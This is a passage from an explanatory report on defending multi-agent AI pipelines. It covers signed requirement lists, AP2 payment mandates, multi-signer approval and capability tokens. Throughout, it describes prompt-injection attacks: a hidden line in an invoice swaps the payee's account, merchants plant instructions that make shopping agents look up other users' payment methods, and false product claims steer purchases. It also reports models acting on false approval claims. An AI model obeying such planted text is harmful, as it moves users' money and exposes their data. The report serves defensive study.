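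In all 38 cases, the relay rewrote a requirement. Without a signature, the code checked the final decision against the attacker's formula and accepted it. When the list was signed, verification failed as soon as it arrived. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, because any sound signature scheme detects a changed message. Verification rejected all 171 altered lists across all the models they tested. Signing made no difference against the false notices, because the list arrived intact and the problem was in something else the agent read.

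The split between 49 and 38 depends on the mix of attacks. The signature contributes more as tampering in transit makes up more of the attacks, from nothing when there is no tampering to nearly everything when it is the main threat.

The benefit of signed checkable lists also depends on the model. Qwen3-8B broke a requirement in 56.2% of runs with structured lists and no attacker, so the code had many ordinary mistakes to catch. Chen and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the study, with 36 tasks, on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-4-12b. With structured lists and no attack, these models produced unsafe outcomes in only 2.8% and 8.3% of runs. Signed checkable lists did worse, at 11.1% and 16.7%, because the orchestrator sometimes wrote a wrong formula and the code then enforced it. For these two models, the signed list helped only under the rewriting attack, where it cut unsafe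 outcomes from 83.3% and 100% to zero.

### Refusing to act

The signed list made the system safer by making it decline to act more often, but it didn't improve the system's decisions. With Qwen3-8B and no attack, the system decided correctly in 43.8% of runs with either the structured or the signed list. With the signed list, it declined to act in another 39.6%. Whether the added safety is worth the refusals depends on who handles them. A wrongly granted access request may go unnoticed for months, whereas a person can sort out a refused one in a few minutes.

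When the relay rewrote a requirement, the system declined to act in 97.9% of runs and never completed a task correctly. An attacker who controls the relay can therefore stop the work but can't get its own version accepted.

A signature shows the receiver that a message has changed but can't restore the original. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for recovering it. The sender uses five routes, such as different gateways or message brokers. Three carry the message and its digest, and two carry only the digest. The receiver accepts the message if at least three routes deliver the same digest.

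The method uses no keys, so an attacker can easily compute a matching digest for an altered message, but it must control three of the five routes to win the vote. In the tests, attacks always failed with one or two compromised routes. On a coding benchmark that also tested higher numbers, attacks always succeeded with three or more. Both results follow from the voting rule. In practice, the protection depends on whether the routes fail independently. The tests couldn't show this because all five routes ran over one backend, and using several routes through the same provider doesn't protect against that provider.

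In one deployment, having a language model judge the messages used 35 times as many tokens as this method, and in other tests it blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs. Lun and colleagues didn't compare their method with signatures, which they consider a burden to manage because every agent needs its own key. An operator who already has the keys could send signed messages over several routes. The receiver would then need only one intact copy, since it could use the signatures to tell which copy was genuine. With or without signatures, the method doesn't help if the sender is compromised or misled, because every route then carries the same bad message.

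### Code and a model as checkers

In the runs with signed lists, Chen and colleagues also had a language model review the merger's first decision, but its verdict did not affect the outcome. The model and the code received the same list and decision. In the two attacks with false notices, 61 of these decisions broke a requirement. The code caught 48 of them (78.7%) and the model caught 36 (59.0%). The code's rate of rejecting correct decisions was also 42.9 percentage points lower than the model's, though this is based on only 28 decisions.

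A better model or prompt might narrow the gap, but Chen and colleagues didn't try one. The other models made too few mistakes for a useful comparison. For example, gpt-oss-20b made only four bad decisions, and the two checkers did equally well on them.

The code missed the 13 violations because the list was wrong, not because of the checking, which is simple logic. In runs without an attack, Qwen3-8B's lists captured 85.1% of the real requirements, but 54 of their 139 entries were preferences that the model had recorded as binding. With the correct list, there were no unsafe outcomes under any condition, and correct decisions without an attack rose from 43.8% to 60.4%.

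### One hostile line before signing

These mistakes were unintentional. Chen and colleagues then attacked the same step deliberately by adding one line to the end of the request before the orchestrator read it. The line said the requirement had been withdrawn, reworded the requirement, or told the orchestrator to leave it out. The white text in the chair invoice also took effect at this point, in material an agent reads before its runtime signs anything. The table shows unsafe outcomes without and with the line.

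| Model | Tasks | Structured list | Signed checkable list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48 | 56.2% → 79.2% | 14.6% → 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 2.8% → 72.2% | 11.1% → 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 36 | 8.3% → 97.2% | 16.7% → 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12 | 0% → 75.0% | 8.3% → 75.0% |

In every unsafe outcome with a signed list, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. The rule that each quotation must appear in the request didn't prevent this, because the hostile line was now part of the request. With Qwen3-8B, the signed list still did better than the structured one, mostly because the code caught violations of requirements that the hostile line hadn't affected.

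With gpt-oss-20b, unsigned lists led to unsafe outcomes in 80.6% of runs and signed ones in 63.9%. Both kinds contained the same corrupted orchestrator output, so the signature can't have protected anything. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in how the later agents responded. If chance variation can produce a gap of 17 points at these sample sizes, smaller gaps between models or formats in this study should be treated with caution. The rises of more than 50 points in gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b are harder to attribute to chance.

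It is hard to say how far the rates carry over to real systems. The tasks are synthetic, with three settings and rules that fit into a formula, unlike many business requirements. Three of the models are small, and the fourth, GPT-5.6 Luna, is OpenAI's low-cost tier, so a flagship model might resist the line better. On the other hand, the researchers used three fixed wordings and did not optimize them, whereas a real attacker would. They also assumed that nobody had compromised the orchestrator. If an attacker had its key, the zero for rewritten requirements would no longer hold.

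### A gate before the signature

Chen and colleagues propose checking the list before signing it, using ordinary code that searches the request for words such as "must", "only" and "never". The code blocks signing if a sentence with such a word has no matching entry in the list, or if an entry quotes a sentence that isn't binding.

If the hostile line says that the VPN rule has been withdrawn and the orchestrator leaves the rule out, the original sentence, with its "must", is still in the request. The gate finds no entry for that sentence and refuses. When the researchers applied the gate to their recorded runs, it blocked all 76 unsafe outcomes that the hostile line had caused in the three main models. This completeness rule alone would have blocked every one.

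The gate also refused many legitimate requests: 45.8% with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. Most of these refusals did little harm. Of the 34 requests it refused, 16 would have ended in an unsafe outcome because of the orchestrator's own mistakes, 13 hadn't produced a decision anyway, and only 5 would have ended correctly.

The perfect score against attacks is a best case, because the researchers took some of the gate's word lists from the attack texts and the attacker couldn't adapt. An attacker could also persuade an orchestrator to quote the right sentence but write the wrong formula, such as one that requires the VPN to be on. The gate checks that the formula mentions the right settings, but not that their values are right.

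A similar completeness rule might have saved the $6,000. The text extracted from the chair invoice contained two account numbers, one visible and one hidden, and the record contained only one. Code that refused to sign when the record omitted an account number would have stopped the payment. But the attacker could edit the file, and could have replaced the visible number instead of adding a hidden one, which this check would have missed.

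### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

When an agent shops for someone, it has to preserve what the user wants to buy and for how much. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for such purchases in September 2025. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. As AP2's home page points out, payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. If an agent buys instead, the merchant and the bank need other evidence that the user agreed.

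AP2 provides this evidence in the form of mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorized. The launch version had three, for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. The version in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items. A Payment Mandate shows the credential provider, such as the user's wallet, that the agent may pay for them. With the user present, a purchase goes as follows:

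1. The shopping agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout for it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates, each containing a hash of the signed checkout.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the user what they are about to approve, and starts the signing once they agree. It has to run on ordinary code, because AP2 allows no language model in this role.
4. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and gives the agent a payment credential.
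5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed and takes the payment.

Because of the hash, nobody can raise the price after the user has approved it or use the Payment Mandate for a different cart.

A user who wants the agent to buy something later on its own approves "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and limits on the purchase, such as a maximum amount or a list of allowed payees. The agent later signs the final, "closed" mandates with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider verify both sets and check that the purchase stays within the limits.

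AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It relies largely on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

### Valid signatures on unintended purchases

The mandates leave out the product descriptions, tool results and messages the agent used to put the purchase together. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had already shown that text in these places could bias an AP2 shopping agent, though only in ten trials with one shoe purchase. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale with AP2's own sample code. The attacker in its tests is a merchant who controls the text and order of its own listings and the contents of the carts it signs.

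One of their attacks planted an instruction to look up another user's payment methods, supposedly for compliance reasons. The agent did so in 90% of 50 trials. This lookup happens before any mandate exists, so no signature covers it. Another attack told the agent to alter the cart, such as by adding an item or redirecting the payment. In 56% of 50 trials, this produced a validly signed cart that didn't match the listing. These rates apply to a merchant who has refined the wording of the attacks, which the researchers did over three rounds, starting from success rates of 32% and 14%.

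In the attack that worked on the widest range of models, the merchant gives no instruction and only claims that the cheaper of two products has been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. The model that Google's sample agents are moving to recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials. The rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across seventeen Google models and was 41.1% for GPT-5.5. It was only 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, which typically declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, suggested a third product or checked with the merchant first. So a model can learn to verify such claims, but a payment protocol can't control which model each shopper uses.

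Google's consumer assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when the researchers pasted the false claim into the chat. When it fetched a web page containing the same sentence, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. Merchants' text normally reaches the assistant through fetched web pages.

A user who is present still has to approve the cart, so their signature does show that they chose the more expensive product. But they chose it because their own agent repeated a false claim, and the mandates don't record that claim. In a dispute, the mandates would show only that the user agreed to buy a listed product at its listed price.

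Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, give an example in which a user asks for one camera for no more than $50 and isn't present for the final purchase. One of the smaller agents that make up the shopping agent is supposed to flag any proposed mandate that exceeds the user's limit, but an update to its instructions has made it accept exceptions that seem justified. The merchant then claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The shopping agent turns this into an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who gets paid.

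The trusted surface shows the user a $50 camera and lists $80 as "checkout headroom". The user has seen no warning, so they approve. Later the merchant signs a checkout for the same camera at $80, and the agent signs the closed mandates. Every signature is valid and the price is within the approved limit.

This is one of five attack demonstrations in the study, which lists 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight of them as high. No complete public AP2 deployment existed at the time, so Aviv and colleagues built their own. The demonstrations show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often they would succeed.

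More signing would help in one of the five. AP2's reference code lets the shopping agent attach unsigned fraud-risk data to a payment. A thief with a stolen card can run their own agent and have it report that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. If the credential provider accepted only data signed by a party allowed to vouch for the check, the thief's report would be rejected.

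### Comparing the purchase with the request

AP2's limits stop some of these attacks when someone fills them in, but its sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty. Louck and colleagues took manipulated purchases from 27 models and tested them against the limits that the other sample agent uses. The list of allowed payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a maximum set at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated ones. But the maximum let through all 597 carts with an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed.

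The researchers therefore built a defense called A-VIP, which saves a copy of each listing when the agent displays it. Before payment, code compares the cart with that copy and rejects any item the agent hadn't displayed, any changed price and any total that doesn't add up. A-VIP also ties payment method lookups to the logged-in user, so the agent can't choose whose payment methods to look up. In the tests, these checks blocked both attacks that rely on planted instructions and didn't reject any legitimate purchases.

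The code checks accepted all 68 carts that resulted from the false claim about a discontinued product. The only remaining sign of a problem was the higher price. A-VIP therefore asks the user to confirm if they haven't set a budget and the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of more expensive products, all 16 without a stated budget. The rule only helps if the user reads the question, and it misses a merchant who promotes an inferior product at the lowest price.

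Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface reject any maximum above the user's limit. To do that in the camera example, it has to get the $50 limit directly from the user, because the merchant has changed the agent's version.

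## What requiring several signatures adds

Most of the attacks so far succeeded by misleading one agent. A company can make this harder by requiring several agents to sign before it acts. For example, it might pay an invoice only if two of three approval agents agree on the account number. How much this helps depends on whether the signers can all go wrong for the same reason.

### The Byzantine generals problem

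Computer scientists have long studied how a group can act together when some of its members are unreliable. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe a commander who sends an order to attack or retreat to several lieutenants. Some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors and may send anything to anyone. The generals need a procedure for passing messages that meets two conditions:

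- Agreement: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- Obedience: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

In a computer system, the commander is whatever supplies a value, such as a radar, and the lieutenants are the processors that use that value. "Loyal" means working correctly.

If the messages are unsigned, a lieutenant knows who delivered a message but can't check what another lieutenant claims to have heard from the commander. Such a procedure then exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. Three generals can't cope with even one traitor, as these two situations show:

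| | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | Attack | Attack |
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Retreat |
| What Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 the order was | Retreat | Retreat |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both situations. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the obedience condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack, so Lieutenant 1 must also attack if the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander's order to retreat. One loyal lieutenant then attacks while the other retreats, which violates the agreement condition.

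Signatures remove the two-thirds threshold. The commander signs each order, and the lieutenants forward the signed orders to each other. A traitorous Lieutenant 2 can't forge the loyal commander's signature on an order to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 has only one valid order, to attack, and follows it. If the commander is the traitor and sends contradictory orders, both lieutenants end up with the same two signed orders, which proves that the commander is a traitor. They then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict. Lamport and colleagues prove that a version with more rounds of forwarding works for any number of traitors. The proof assumes that the generals can detect a missing message, which in practice requires time limits and synchronized clocks.

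Agents could use this method to catch a sender that sends them conflicting messages. If the intake agent signed one account number for the approval agent and another for the payment agent, those two agents could compare their records and refuse to pay.

But neither condition requires the order to be good. If a disloyal commander signs the same bad order for everyone, the lieutenants find no conflict and all obey it. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution guarantees only that all processors use the same value. The intake agent in the chair invoice example even counts as a loyal commander, because it follows the procedure correctly. The obedience condition therefore requires the other agents to use the account number it sent, which is the attacker's.

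Operators should also leave the procedure to ordinary code, because language models can be bad at carrying it out. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), 15 honest agents tried to agree on one whole number while two saboteurs pushed them apart. More than two-thirds of the agents were honest, but they agreed in only 9 of 30 trials. When code first removed the two highest and two lowest proposals, they agreed in all 30. The model was small (Llama 3.2 3B), and the saboteurs pushed toward the extremes, where this filter works best. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) also found that a single faulty agent made agreement collapse among agents running Qwen3 models.

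### The authority cut

In a two-of-three rule, the approval agents don't need to exchange messages as the generals do. The payment tool just counts valid signatures. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu and colleagues analyze such rules by separating three questions about an agent system:

- Delivery: which agents can send messages to which others?
- Authorization: which groups of signers can approve an action?
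- Execution: which agents can ask a tool to carry out the action, and does the tool check the approval first?

Suppose nobody has approved a $100 expense claim. One agent may relay a message that the claim has been approved, and another may ask the payment tool to pay it, though neither has the authority to approve anything.

The authority cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker has to compromise to get a valid approval for a false claim. If 𝒬ₓ is the collection of signer groups that can approve action x, the cut is

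κ(x) = min |Q| over all groups Q in 𝒬ₓ.

An attacker must compromise one signer if a single signature is enough, and two if the action needs any two of three signers or both of two named signers. Unlike requiring both named signers, a two-of-three rule still works when one signer is unavailable, but it gives the attacker three pairs to choose from instead of one.

The authority cut depends on each signer controlling its own key, the tool verifying signatures correctly, and honest signers never signing unsupported false claims. A misled agent violates the last condition. If the hidden line in an invoice misleads two of the three approval agents, the attacker gets a valid approval without compromising any of them, even though the authority cut is two.

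### How models and tools handled approvals

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick, though not every model took part in every experiment. Each task had two versions containing the same claim, for instance that an expense had been approved, but the claim was true in only one of them. The model had no way to tell which version it had, so the experiments measured how readily it acted on a claim, not how well it could spot a false one.

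In one experiment, the claim was false and came with an invalid proof of approval. Llama still asked the tool to carry out the action in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The tool carried out none of these requests because its code checked each proof first. The design guaranteed that result, so it isn't evidence about the models' judgment. It does show why the check belongs in the tool, where it protects the operator from invalid proofs as well with Llama as with Claude.

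The models could react only to defects that were visible in their text, such as an old date. In a related test of ten kinds of defective proof, only the replay of an old proof made at least three of the models much more cautious. It reduced requests by 73.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude and 33.3 for Nemotron.

The tool couldn't stop a false claim that had enough valid signatures. In a test with Llama, it acted on false claims only when the number of compromised signers reached the authority cut, and then it always did. Claude and Nemotron had failed preliminary checks of their behavior, which left only a model that behaved as the test required. But the tool's acceptance of the false claims doesn't depend on the model, because the tool had no independent information about whether they were true.

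A higher signature threshold can also make a model less useful. In another experiment, Claude proposed acting on a false claim in 40.0% of trials when one signature was enough and the attacker controlled that signer. The rate fell to 3.3% when the rule required two of three signatures and the attacker controlled two signers. But under that rule Claude went ahead in only 0.8% of trials where the claim was true, so it was mostly refusing to act, whether the claim was true or false.

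### Delegated authority and identity labels

Evidence of authority can make a model more willing to act on claims without making it better at telling true ones from false ones. Claude chose to act on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often when they came with authenticated delegation (verified identity and authority to approve) than when they were unsigned. For Nemotron, the increase was 33 to 38 points. Both models also acted more often on true claims, by similar amounts. The experiment had 24 tasks, and only these two models passed its checks.

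Identity and authority came together in that experiment, so it couldn't show which mattered. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran another on 60 different tasks, changing only the information displayed about the source. The table shows how often each model chose to act on a false claim.

| Information shown with the claim | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsigned) | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
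| Wording that asserts authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Outdated or out-of-scope source | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Metadata that gives no authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

A verified identity had no effect on Claude or Llama, which were already at or near the ends of the scale. It stopped Nemotron from acting, even on true claims. Nemotron also reacted strongly to metadata that should have made no difference, so its response to the identity label may have little to do with identity. An operator can't assume that displaying a verified name will make a model more careful or more compliant.

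The route a message took had little effect by itself. When the final text was the same, none of 27 comparisons between routes showed a large difference. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the results depended on the model. With GPT-5.4, one route led to action on false claims 33.3 points less often than another. With Llama, the same route led to it 6.7 points more often. The two routes differed in several respects, so the cause is unclear.

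Zhu and colleagues used only synthetic tasks and mostly studied delivery, authorization and execution in separate experiments. They also tried to test all three together, but excluded the results because some forwarding agents produced malformed messages. The rates therefore don't show how often a complete system would fail in practice.

### Three signers and one poisoned source

Some invented numbers show how much a shared source matters. Suppose three approval agents each sign a wrong account number 5% of the time, and the company pays if any two of them sign. Assume the worst case, in which agents that err at the same time sign the same wrong number. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

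3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

The rule cuts the error rate to about a seventh of a single signer's. But now suppose that four-fifths of each agent's errors come from one source that all three read, such as a tampered invoice. In 4% of cases, the source misleads all three together. In the other 96%, each agent errs separately with probability r = 0.01/0.96, or about 1.04%, which keeps its total error rate at 5%. The chance of a wrong payment is then

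0.04 + 0.96 × (3r²(1 − r) + r³) ≈ 0.0403, or about 4%.

Each agent is as accurate as before, but the rule now prevents only about a fifth of the wrong payments that a single signer would let through. Stricter rules don't help much either:

| Rule | Independent errors | Four-fifths from one source |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 4.0% |
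| Three of five | 0.1% | 4.0% |

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proves the general result behind the last column. If a shared cause leads enough signers to approve the same bad action, the chance of a bad approval is at least as high as the chance of that cause occurring. The paper also proves that a group can approve an invalid action even if every member authenticates correctly, follows the protocol and signs only once.

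### Counting sources as well as signers

In a second paper, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), He and Yu propose a measure that, unlike the authority cut, counts sources of error rather than signers. It is the smallest number of faults that could reach enough signers to approve an action. If all three approval agents read the same invoice, the authority cut is two, but this measure is one because a single bad invoice can reach them all. Adding agents while still requiring two signatures can never raise this measure.

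Whether two agents have separate sources depends on how far back the operator traces the information. The agents may query different services, but if both services read the same database, one wrong entry can mislead both agents. In the invoice example, a supplier file would be a separate source only if nobody had updated it from the tampered invoice.

He and Yu simulated a rule requiring two of three reviewers to approve an action, with one source of evidence faulty. When all the reviewers used that source, they approved an unsafe action in 97.3% of trials if they represented the same model and 96.8% if they represented different models. With three separate sources and the same model, the rate fell to 6.7%. The simulated reviewers erred at rates He and Yu had programmed, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how real models would behave.

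An operator who knows that two signers share a source can count them as one. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested this with three models and a rule that required two trusted parties to vouch for information. When the attacker had compromised two parties that depended on the same upstream source, attacks succeeded 67% of the time if each party counted separately and never if the two counted as one. When the compromised parties were unrelated, attacks succeeded 67% of the time under either method, and stopping them meant requiring a third party to vouch.

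### Using different models

Signers that use models from different developers may still make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 pairs, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. If the models had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

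Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of independent votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation between the models was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above about 2.6. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

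*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar overlap among ten open-weight models judging text quality. Their ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using more accurate models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors overlap more. It also found more overlap among models from the same developer.

None of these studies tested payment approvals, and people also disagree about some of Kohli's sentence pairs. The overlap was also smaller than in the invented example above, where the correlation between two agents' errors is about 0.79. If a shared source produced a correlation of 0.39 instead, the two-of-three rule would fail about 2.3% of the time, which is less than half the error rate of a single signer but about three times the rule's failure rate with independent signers.

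Different models can help with the chair invoice, because one of them may detect that it contains two account numbers. But they cannot replace a signer with information from outside the invoice.

### The Bybit theft

People can also be tricked into signing something other than what they see. In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which kept funds in a wallet that required several people's signatures. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) describes how the thieves compromised a developer's machine at the company that supplied the wallet software, then added malicious code to the wallet's interface. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but their signatures approved replacing the code that controlled the wallet with code that the thieves controlled.

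Each signer approved the transaction, but they all relied on the same compromised interface to see what it did. The thieves didn't break the cryptography or steal the signers' keys. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) attributes the loss partly to a lack of independent checks on the transaction before approval.

*Intent-Bound Authorization* proposes that independent signers work out what a transaction will do from the exact bytes they are about to sign, without relying on a display. At Bybit, this could have revealed that the supposed transfer would replace the wallet's code. The signers would still need to get their byte-reading software from separate suppliers, because one tampered update to shared software could mislead them all again.

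## Checks that look at content and authority instead of identity

The payment agent's runtime verified two signatures before the $6,000 left the company, but nobody checked whether account 88213045 belonged to Oakline. Operators can close this gap with four kinds of check: inspecting what a message contains, limiting what an agent may do, tracking where data came from, and comparing a claim with a record that the sender doesn't control.

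### Inspecting content

The simplest check is a schema, a list of the fields a message must contain and the values each may take. A schema for the intake agent's record could require an eight-digit account number, a whole number of cents and a product code from a catalog. The record would then have no free text that could carry an injected instruction to the next agent. But a record with the attacker's account number would still pass, because that number also has eight digits. Comparing the record with the purchase order wouldn't catch it either, because the order lists no account.

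An injection filter is a model that classifies incoming text as safe or as an attack. Here it would read the invoice before the intake agent does. The hidden line is hard to classify because honest suppliers also write to say they have changed banks.

Filters do much worse against attackers who adapt than against known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked four filters with an automated search that used each filter's verdict and confidence score to revise its text. Over 90% of attacks succeeded against three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor), and 71% succeeded against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts weren't obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

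A stranger who sends invoices doesn't see confidence scores, and the attacker in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) didn't either, learning only whether an attack had worked. The study built partly on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading text with planted instructions. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks, but adapted ones succeeded 28.0% of the time.

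Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked far more often when the user told the agent to follow a document's instructions, as in "do what this email asks", than when the user named the action. Narrow instructions therefore help, but an agent told to "pay this invoice" still takes the account number from the invoice.

*WARD* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It describes a filter for web agents that its developers trained in rounds against an attacker that searched for texts the filter missed. The filter cut attack success to 0% on one benchmark. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only this kind of training produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in the training. A determined outside team would be a harder test of WARD than its developers' own attacker.

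Models have also become harder to mislead. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark. But an attacker whose first invoice fails can easily send another. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Even if an attack works only 1% of the time, 200 independent attempts have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

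Content checks are far more reliable when software can compare the content with the right answer. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds of attack, but an output filter prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. To check a supplier's account number this way, the company needs a source for the correct number. Asking a second model to judge the record doesn't provide that source, and in Chen and colleagues' tests a model judge caught fewer violations than ordinary code did.

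### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler carried out the request using its own permission. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem.

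Identifying the compiler wouldn't have helped, because it was the right compiler. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* that the same thing can happen when an agent passes untrusted content to an agent with more privileges. In the invoice example, the payment agent uses its own privileges to move the company's money on behalf of an attacker who couldn't move it directly.

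Hardy proposed fixing this with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name one resource and grant the right to use it. Users would then have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and they would have had none for the billing file.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply this idea to AI agents. In their system, AgentCap, an agent has no standing permission to use a tool. Each call goes through four steps:

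1. The model proposes the call and declares a purpose from a fixed list.
2. A policy engine, which is ordinary code, checks the proposal against the operator's rules.
3. If the proposal passes, the engine signs a token for this agent, session, action and resource. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of calls.
4. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the token, checks that nobody has revoked it or used it up, and forwards the call.

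In their sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. An agent can pass a token on, but only in a weaker form. Write a for the action, r for the resource, b for the number of calls, e for the expiry time and d for how many more times the agents may pass the token on. A new token with values a′, r′, b′, e′ and d′ is valid only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

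As in the delegation chains described earlier, no agent can hand over more authority than it has. Messages carry no authority. If the hidden line had been an instruction to delete the supplier file, the intake agent could have carried it out only if the operator's rules let that agent delete files.

The actual attack is harder to stop this way, since the payment agent's job is to pay invoices like this $6,000 one. Limits on authority cap the loss but don't identify the right account. AgentCap therefore adds a rule that a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, must also appear in a source the operator has marked as trusted, such as the user's instruction. This would block the attacker's account number, but it would also block Oakline's real one if that appeared only on the invoice.

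Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark. Each cell shows the result without AgentCap, then with it.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
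| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each check takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, so most of the effort goes into writing the rules. Someone has to decide which purposes, combinations and arguments to allow for every tool. In one of the researchers' own policies, two rules conflicted, so no agent could delete a customer, and the researchers found this only with an analysis program. They also had AgentDojo's list of user tasks when they wrote the rules for it. A real operator has to anticipate requests, and will probably block more legitimate work.

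AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which drops by 30% after every refused call. With the default settings, three refusals in a row lower the score from 0.8 to 0.27, and the system revokes all the agent's permissions. Similarly, Shi and colleagues argue that an agent should be allowed to act only if trust in its inputs and plan exceeds the risk of the action by a set margin. Lowering trust after each refusal helps against an agent that keeps probing for gaps in the rules. But an attacker could shut down the payment agent by sending it three invoices with bad account numbers.

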